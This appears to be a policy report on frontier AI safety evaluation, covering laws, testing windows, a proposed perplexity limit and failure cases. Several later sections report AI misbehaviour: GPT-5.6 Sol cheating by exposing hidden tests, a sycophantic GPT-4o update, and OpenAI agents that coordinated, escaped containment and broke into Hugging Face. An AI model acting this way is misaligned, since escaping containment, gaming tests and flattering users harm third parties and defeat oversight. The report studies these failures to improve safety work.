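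The audit required by Illinois's AI safety law checks whether a company complies with the law, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. If a company's framework sets its threshold for danger too high, an auditor could still confirm that the company followed the framework. The audit is also annual, while Anthropic announced Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 within about five months. It can reveal a company's bad habits, but it can't supply the safety evidence for each of those releases. The company has to publish the audit report, with redactions, so outsiders will learn something about how the company works.

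### Voluntary measures in the United States

The federal government relies on developers' cooperation. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. The Seoul commitments to publish safety frameworks followed in 2024. Neither pledge carried a penalty, but California's law has since made parts of the Seoul commitments binding.

President Trump added a voluntary arrangement for cybersecurity on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The Director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

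The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive the model. The government and the developer then choose those partners together, so that organisations such as critical infrastructure operators can use the model to strengthen their defences.

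The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, and the order sets no period between that and public release, so this is not a 30-day safety review before public release. "Up to" also makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would be within the order's terms. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

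The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. A developer can decline to take part, or take part and still release a model that worries the government. The framework also doesn't cover biological weapons or a model's own conduct. It gives the government no power to delay a release, but it does provide early warning, which is useful to the people who have to repair government computer systems.

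### Criteria that nobody outside can check

The tests under the executive order are classified. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the public has no right to see the tasks, the scores or the threshold. If the government announced that a new model was not a covered frontier model, an outside expert could not tell whether the model had failed hard tasks or officials had used weak elicitation.

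Outsiders also couldn't detect whether officials had moved a threshold. Suppose officials decided in August that a model was covered if it solved half of the tasks. In November, a model solves 55%, and they raise the threshold to 60% because they now think the tasks are too easy. They may be right, but outsiders couldn't distinguish this change from one made to please the developer.

There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. A realistic cyberattack test might contain security holes that nobody has fixed, and publishing it would help real attackers. Developers could also train on published tasks, deliberately or by accident. The threshold may need some protection too, since a developer that knew the exact figure could keep its model's score just below it.

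The government could accept these arguments and still publish how many tasks it uses, what general skills they require, how skilled people perform on them and how hard its testers try to bring out a model's ability. It could also give the threshold to an independent reviewer with a security clearance, who would later confirm publicly that nobody had changed it. This is STREAM's method for handling developers' sensitive details, applied to the government. Until the government does something like this, a favourable result from its classified tests should add little to the public's confidence in a model, though it may reasonably give more confidence to officials who have seen the evidence.

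### Evidence, disclosure and testing time

The table compares the standard, laws and executive order as they stood on 5 December 2026. "Evidence" means a developer must support a conclusion about risk or compliance, and "disclosure" means it must report what it did and found, however little that was.

| Measure | Evidence or disclosure | Protection for testing time | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
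| STREAM | Detailed disclosure of test methods and results | None; the developer reports how long staff had to consider results | None; voluntary |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Evidence to the AI Office that risks are acceptable | Enough time for evaluators, with at least 20 business days as a guide | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Public disclosure; the developer must also follow its own framework | Only what the developer's framework promises | $1 million per violation |
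| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Public disclosure; the developer must also follow its own framework | Only what the developer's framework promises | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Public disclosure; from 2028, also evidence of compliance through a yearly audit | Only what the developer's framework promises | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Executive Order 14409 | Neither; the developer may give the government access to test the model | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model, with no minimum | None; voluntary |

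## How release schedules cut testing time

Of the rules and pledges now in force, only the EU's Code of Practice suggests a minimum time for evaluators, normally 20 business days. Elsewhere, the developer mostly decides how long they get. Since 2025, several accounts have described evaluators having a week or less between first access to a model and its release.

### The evidence on testing windows

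In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3, according to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, adds that some testers had less than a week. One of them told the newspaper: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." People involved in the process said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

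The newspaper's sources also complained about the tests themselves. OpenAI had promised to check for serious misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by retraining copies of its models on specialised data. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a biology task after such training, but gave no result for any newer model. Testers sometimes worked on checkpoints that OpenAI was still developing, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

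OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard requires developers to retrain a model for testing. Automation could explain why the same tests now take fewer days, but not why OpenAI had not run the retraining tests on its newer models.

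The figures for Anthropic are firmer because they come from the company's own release reports, which Charnock and colleagues cite. In 2025, the outside evaluators Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and those who evaluated Claude Sonnet 4 had about a week. Both periods were roughly a quarter of what the EU's Code suggests.

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, some testers say they get days with a model when they used to get weeks. They often share a single access point with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, also concludes that outside evaluators lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests.

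Evidence from late 2026 is more mixed. METR had access to a snapshot of Mythos 5.2 at least 47 days before Anthropic released the model, longer than the EU's guideline, but the snapshot was early. OpenAI's release report for Astra doesn't state how much time outside red teams had. Embedded assessments last much longer than a typical testing window (four months for Apollo Research at OpenAI). However, they cover models during training and internal use, and don't guarantee anyone a minimum time with the next release.

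### What testimony can show

The accounts agree well enough to establish that some outside evaluators have had only days to test a frontier model. They are much weaker evidence of how common this is or how fast testing time has shrunk. The comparison between GPT-4 and o3 covers only two models, and it sets six months of testing by a whole company against one tester's access. That tester might have had little time in 2023 too.

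People with a complaint are more likely to talk to a reporter, which would make the problem look worse than it is. But many testers can't speak freely, which would make it look better. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. He thinks this dependence causes the short testing windows and limited access. It's hard to know which bias is larger.

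None of these sources isolates the effect of pace. Charnock and colleagues base their argument for longer evaluation windows on how evaluations work, and they don't compare what similar teams found in different amounts of time. Comparing published evaluations wouldn't isolate the effect either, because a developer might give evaluators more time with a model it was already worried about. Evaluators would then find more problems in longer windows partly because those models were worse.

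An experiment could isolate the effect of testing time. A developer could plant known faults in an older model, give some teams five days to test it and others 20, and count the faults each team found. This would need several teams of similar skill, but it wouldn't delay any release. Until somebody does it, the case for longer testing windows depends mostly on reasoning from how testing works.

### Five days and 20 days

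Before evaluators can start measuring a model, they have to connect it to their software, learn its settings and check that the first results make sense. Suppose this takes three days, and they can then run 2,000 trials a day. Five days of access leaves two days for testing, or 4,000 trials. Twenty days of access is four times as long, but it leaves 17 days for testing, or 34,000 trials, which is 8.5 times as many.

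In general, the number of trials is

*n* = *r*(*W* − *s*)

where *W* is the length of the window, *s* the set-up time and *r* the number of trials per day. The closer the window is to the set-up time, the more each extra day matters. With a three-day window, the evaluators would get no results at all.

The extra trials help more with finding a rare fault than with measuring an average score. A fault that appears in one in 10,000 responses has a 33% chance of showing up in 4,000 trials and a 97% chance in 34,000. The margin of error on an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so it would be about 2.9 times narrower after the longer window. These figures assume independent trials, so the evaluators would have to spend part of the extra time writing new tasks, because repeating the old ones would add much less.

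Small changes in the conditions can have a large effect on a short window.

| Condition | Trials in 5 days | Trials in 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Three days of set-up, then 2,000 trials a day | 4,000 | 34,000 |
| A technical fault costs one day | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| Four teams share the daily limit equally | 1,000 | 8,500 |
| A new checkpoint arrives after day 4 and needs one day of set-up | 0 on the new version | 30,000 on the new version |
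| Evaluators finish the set-up before the window opens | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Automation cuts the set-up to one day | 8,000 | 38,000 |
| Automation allows 20,000 trials a day | 40,000 | 340,000 |

Changes to the model during testing are the hardest of these problems to solve. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a model may change over 20 business days, leaving evaluators with a version too different from the one the developer releases. A developer could freeze the model for the whole window, but that would delay the release. It could instead give evaluators early access and then a shorter period with the final version to repeat the tests whose results are most likely to have changed.

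Finding a fault also creates more work. Suppose the evaluators spend three days on set-up and find a jailbreak after two days of testing. The developer takes four days to repair the filter, and the evaluators need three more to attack the repaired version, so the whole process takes 12 days. If the repair fails, a second repair and retest would end on day 19, just inside the 20-day window. In the five-day window, the evaluators would find the jailbreak on the last day, leaving no time to repair it.

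Unexpected behaviour can take even longer to resolve. While measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests it was supposed to pass. On another, it extracted source code describing the expected answer. METR found that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and counted such attempts. METR had good access, including the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning, but even with more access it could not have known in advance which tasks the model would cheat on.

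Evaluators who are short of time tend to give up the slowest methods. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build software suited to the model or repeat tests that failed. They can still run public benchmarks and try familiar attacks, which are good at finding obvious problems.

These quick methods also provide some of the weakest evidence that a model is safe. Active Site's trial with novices took eight weeks in the laboratory, before any analysis, so it could not fit into a 20-day window, let alone a five-day one. METR needs one to two weeks per model for its long agent tasks. Retraining a model on dangerous material also takes time, and OpenAI had reportedly not run that test on its newer models. Readers of a release report may not learn which tests the evaluators left out, because the report describes the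 ones they had time for.

### Competition and the rules that allow for it

A developer that delays a release to run more tests loses customers and revenue, while most of the benefit goes to other people if the tests prevent a disaster. Two developers might both prefer that they each test for an extra month, but neither wants to be the only one.

A testing window of 20 business days is long compared with the time between releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later. Four weeks of testing would take up about two-fifths of that interval. Some of the testing could overlap with other work, but the developer would have to stop changing the model much earlier than it otherwise might.

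Evaluators also compete with customers for computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that after Astra's launch, OpenAI had so little computing power to spare that it stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company with such a shortage has a commercial reason to keep testers' usage limits low, though there is no direct evidence that OpenAI did.

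Competition may also make the tests less informative. IAPS warns that competition could push developers towards models that no longer reason in readable text. Evaluators would then need other ways to find out whether a model had recognised a test or deliberately underperformed, and those would probably take longer.

Some frameworks explicitly take competitors into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The same revision narrowed the framework's scope. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the framework no longer treated mass manipulation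 and disinformation as a critical risk.

Anthropic's 2026 policy allows a similar argument based on marginal risk, but decisions that rely on it need higher approval.

The case for such rules is reasonable, because holding back a better-protected model may prevent little harm if anyone can already get the same dangerous help from a competitor's. But a developer needs time to establish how dangerous the competitor's model is, and a hurried comparison could easily be wrong. Under these rules, standards could also fall a long way without either company deciding to lower them much, as one relaxes a safeguard because of the other's release and the other then treats the relaxed safeguard as the new normal.

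These rules concern safeguards and risk, and affect the length of testing only indirectly. A developer that expects its obligations to weaken when a competitor releases a model has less reason to spend an extra month proving that it meets them.

### Automation and staged release

OpenAI's reply about automation is convincing for tests that a program can run and mark. In the worked example, evaluators running ten times as many trials a day could complete 40,000 in five days, more than they could in 20 days at the old rate. A shorter set-up also helps, especially when the testing window is short. Counting only the days can therefore exaggerate how much testing a developer has lost.

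Faster testing software doesn't help outside evaluators who have already reached the developer's usage limit. Automation also can't make novices learn laboratory skills sooner, and it only partly speeds up expert attacks. An existing program may also fail to recognise the new behaviour that matters most. After GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in unfamiliar ways, METR had to decide what its scores meant, and repeating the same tests would not have settled that.

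Tests are also becoming more expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. His team would have to buy them, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One AI company suggested having its model search the open internet for new vulnerabilities instead. That would be quicker, but it would test a potentially dangerous hacking model on other people's systems.

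Another reply is that a developer can release a model in stages, starting with vetted users and widening access after seeing what happens. The UK AI Security Institute has described testing at intervals across a model's life. Evaluators would test again when a model overtakes the previous best, when the developer adds tools or lets customers retrain it, and when outside researchers find new ways to draw out its abilities.

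Early users can produce far more evidence than testers can in any testing window. If 10,000 vetted users each made ten requests a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests would appear about ten times a day. A test team that ran 4,000 trials would probably miss it. The developer still has to notice the fault, though, and vetted users may never make the kinds of requests an attacker would.

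Staged release works best for faults that are fairly common, easy to recognise and not too harmful the first time. It is a poor way to discover that a model can help create a biological weapon. It also requires that the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

### Testing before a release is planned

Staged release and faster tests both address risks that arise when outsiders get access. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that waiting until then is too late. Crash tests work for cars because cars mainly endanger people once customers drive them, but a powerful model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps even during training.

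Theft is a particular problem with relying on a final check before release. A company can end internal use or take a model offline, but someone could steal the weights as long as they exist. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast what a model could do and to avoid developing models that their safeguards couldn't handle. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous abilities before large numbers of staff started to use a model. METR still considered testing before public release probably necessary, but not sufficient.

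In 2025, the concern that AI models could cause harm before release was mostly hypothetical. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had already written, Axios reported, that external deployment "is just no longer the important barrier for harm". One incident can't show how often models cause harm before release, but it is enough reason to reject a system that checks them only at the end of development.

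Early testing would also make the last few days more useful. In the worked example, evaluators who had finished their set-up on a previous checkpoint could run 10,000 trials instead of 4,000 in a five-day window. They would also have time to recognise strange behaviour and build tests for it.

Testing early checkpoints would require evaluators to test several versions of each model, and there are already too few qualified people. Results from an early checkpoint may not apply to the final one. If the developer uses the results to guide training, the same tests become less informative later. A developer could also use months of early access to excuse a very short final testing period, even though millions of people will use the final version. Early tests reduce the work left for the end, but someone still has to check how the final version differs from those tested earlier.

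### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity had raised its concern. The company planned to secure its research environments, expand its monitoring of models' reasoning and do more alignment research. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to some of the company's reinforcement learning.

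It is unclear whether anybody got more time to test Astra as a result. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. Pausing the training of future models can free staff and computing power to examine the current one, but it doesn't by itself change the release date.

The other pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI, the pause covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models, so the 11 days allowed time for repairs but added no testing time. Repairs were the right priority because a test can itself cause harm if the model can reach systems outside the test environment.

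Both pauses show that a leading developer can interrupt its own work when it is worried enough. They are weaker evidence that it would delay a release just because evaluators wanted more time. OpenAI paused after an incident each time, and the first time it also had signs of a dangerous new capability. Evaluators who just haven't finished testing have no such evidence.

OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It gave no figure. The claim is plausible, but it also serves OpenAI's aim of getting its competitors to accept the same limits. Earlier in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers. Siddiqui notes that agreement could be hard to reach.

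### A limit on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way for AI developers to slow down together. Each developer would promise not to cross common limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. Stanciuc (2026) reported the proposal on 23 November in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

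The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before it learns to be an assistant. For a text of *N* words or parts of words, the average loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th word before seeing it. Perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

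Perplexity has the advantages of saturating more slowly than a benchmark and tracking improvements in both computing power and training methods. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though they give competitors a clearer view of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for sharing them and considered perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

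Anthropic replied on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's figures too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another objection from Anthropic, that a limit would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

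There is good evidence that perplexity misses much of a model's capability. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Under a limit on perplexity alone, the two models would have counted as about equal.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models with open weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, so six months of progress would take about a year. Ivanov isn't confident that the result would apply to them, particularly if a limit led companies to put all their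 effort into later stages of training.

A company could also game the perplexity measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they would have to inspect training data and methods to catch subtler ones. It may sometimes be unclear whether an unusual method is cheating or just a different way to train a model.

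They also worry about an overhang, meaning progress that companies make but don't use. If researchers continue to find better training methods during a slowdown, a company that breaks the agreement, or a thief, could catch up very quickly. Lorica reports that Anthropic shares this concern. Delaying releases has a similar effect, because companies build up stronger models that the public hasn't seen. Longer testing windows therefore make security and internal monitoring more important.

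Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal. An overhang is a net harm only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time did good, and companies could add limits on training methods afterwards. Their judgement seems fair, provided an outside body checks the figures. OpenAI hasn't yet said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

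The proposal would also affect testing windows only indirectly. It would hold back the next large jump in pretraining until safeguards were ready, which could give evaluators months to improve their methods. But it would allow frequent updates through reinforcement learning, and a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o3 needs thorough testing too. Unless the agreement also set a minimum testing window, a company could stay within the limit on pretraining and still give outside evaluators only five days with each new model.

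## What happened when evaluations were missing or weak

China's leading AI companies have not published safety test results for most of their models. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. Only nine of the 31 had results at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

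The 3.6% figure may underrate the companies' best recent models because it weights minor variants the same as flagships and covers releases from as early as two years before any developer had a frontier safety framework. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, so its figures don't show whether American or European developers do better.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies from all three regions. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June and sent each a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas.

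Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, one of the areas graded. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D−, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. This area covers dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, uplift trials, independent review, outside testing before release and rewards for people who find flaws.

The reviewers found three gaps at almost every company:

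- No company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model that the index examined.
- Almost no company had a truly independent party review its safety tests.
- Companies had done little to examine the risks of internal deployment. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it acknowledged that outsiders finished only after "some period of broad internal use".

The first gap is understandable, because Active Site's trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and the leading companies now release models every few months. But it leaves the newest models without the most direct evidence of what they add to people's abilities. Since June, the second gap has begun to close because Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to embedded assessments.

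The letter grades are less informative than the list of gaps. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Future of Life Institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, so a company that tested carefully and published nothing could get the same grade as one that never tested. Not answering the survey doesn't explain every low grade, however, since Z.ai answered it and still failed.

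### Not published or not tested

Both surveys measure what companies publish, but companies may have tested models in private. Based on SemiAnalysis's figures alone, the number of models that nobody tested could be anywhere from zero to 826.

Some testing of Chinese models takes place out of public view. In July 2025, CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, released safety and security evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine of them medium risk. But CAICT anonymises most of the results it reports, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Readers therefore often can't tell which models did badly.

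To a hospital choosing a model, an unpublished test is worth about as much as no test, because the hospital can't rely on a test it has never seen. But counting unpublished tests as missing would mislead someone who wants to know how carefully companies work. The remedies also differ, since a company that has already tested its model could publish the results within days, while one that hasn't needs staff, tasks and time.

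A developer that publishes its safety evidence late may have had that evidence when it decided to release the model, but early users have to trust the developer without seeing it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without publishing a safety report. It advertised the model as its most capable yet, ahead on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". A Google spokesperson first told Nolan and Kahn (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (*Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

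Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, was six pages long. In it, Google put off a detailed technical report until the 2.5 series became generally available and promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon". Dataconomy (2025) quotes a critic who pointed out that Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

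Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but outsiders did not have the results. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) describe two possible explanations from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank. Google might not have finished its safety tests by mid-April, or it might have finished them and decided to withhold the results until the model was no longer a "preview". Google used that label while also offering the model widely to American college students.

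Google had made several relevant promises, including one at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. These reports were to include the results of dangerous-capability tests where Google could responsibly disclose them. Google denied breaking its commitments. The wording that Nolan and Kahn quote sets no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report was enough. That would be a weak defence, because people need to know about a model's risks when they start using it.

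A longer report appeared in late June. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit. According to TIME, they included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, name its outside testers, and give the dates of their work. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that Google replied that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. When asked about this in April, the company had not answered.

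Google's reply makes it more likely that the main failure was in reporting, though it left out when the outsiders tested the model and what they found. The case is good evidence that a voluntary promise to publish can fail under competitive pressure, but it isn't evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The missing results still mattered because the model beat human experts on some chemistry and biology tests, as Reed and colleagues later found.

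Besides Google's case, Nolan and Kahn note that OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks after launch, and that Meta's report for Llama 4 drew similar complaints about its length and detail.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 with no safety report and no plan to write one. A spokesperson explained that it was "not a frontier model", according to an extract from TechCrunch's story in AllSides (2025). OpenAI reasoned that o3 and o4-mini, which it released two days later with a full report, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

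This could have been the start of a relative assessment, but OpenAI published no comparison of the models' dangerous abilities. Coding and mathematics benchmarks don't measure how much a model knows about pathogens. Kahn and Nolan also point out that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model that had shown some risks, though below OpenAI's danger threshold. Without a report, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold.

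Even a good comparison of GPT-4.1's abilities with o3's would not have shown how well GPT-4.1's safeguards worked. Some of its safety scores became public in May, when OpenAI added it to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, which was worse than o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. It scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people. A model can be less capable than o3 and also easier to misuse, so o3's safety report can't replace one on GPT-4.1.

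The scores show that OpenAI had tested GPT-4.1 by May, but not whether it had done so before releasing the model in April. OpenAI also opened a public Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish its internal results more often, according to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI's head of safety systems maintained that GPT-4.1 didn't raise the same safety considerations as a frontier model.

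There is no sign that GPT-4.1 caused serious harm. The case mainly shows that a developer can avoid a reporting promise by deciding that a model falls outside it. This is easy when the promise covers "frontier" models, because each new top model moves the others further from the frontier without making them any safer.

### The GPT-4o update

Eleven days after launching GPT-4.1, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

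OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published a week after the release, is the best source on what went wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful when tested separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check.

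OpenAI checked the update in four ways before launch:

| Check | Result | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | OpenAI mentions no failure | They mostly covered harm by malicious users. |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update | It measured approval, which flattery can raise. |
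| Expert staff using the model | Some felt that it was "slightly" off | Managers gave more weight to the other results. |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discourages it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to release a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made their work part of the launch process.

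The trial with users was a small staged release, and the fault was common and easy to notice, which is when staged release should work best. It failed because OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing. If 55% of 10,000 users had preferred the new version, the margin of error would have been about one percentage point. With 100,000 users, it would have been about 0.3 points, and OpenAI would have been more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

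OpenAI saw the problem within two days of the full release. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The company said the launch was "the wrong call".

OpenAI's admission is strong evidence of a gap in the tests, because the company had little to gain by making it. There is much less evidence about harm. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice during those few days.

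### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could carry out cyberattacks with the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. The tests were safe only if the models could not get out of the test environment, which OpenAI (2026) described as "highly isolated" in its first statement on the breach.

Working as agents, the models exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that they carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

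OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. The dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | Senior incident staff did not learn how significant the messages were. |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a cyberattack test. | Staff on duty advised that the test need not stop. |
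| 5 July | Staff found that someone or something had taken control of the internal service. | They took it offline, added protections and resumed testing on 7 July. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through another flaw. | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | None until 19 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach by an unknown AI system. | The next day, OpenAI asked whether the breach had affected its own data. |
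| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents. | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face. |

Before the breach, OpenAI therefore had evidence that its containment was weak. It lacked evidence that the repaired system would hold against a model able to find new flaws, and it lacked monitoring that could reliably catch an escape in time.

The test made matters worse because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. When agents couldn't solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

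### Six days of outside investigation

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents separate from one another.

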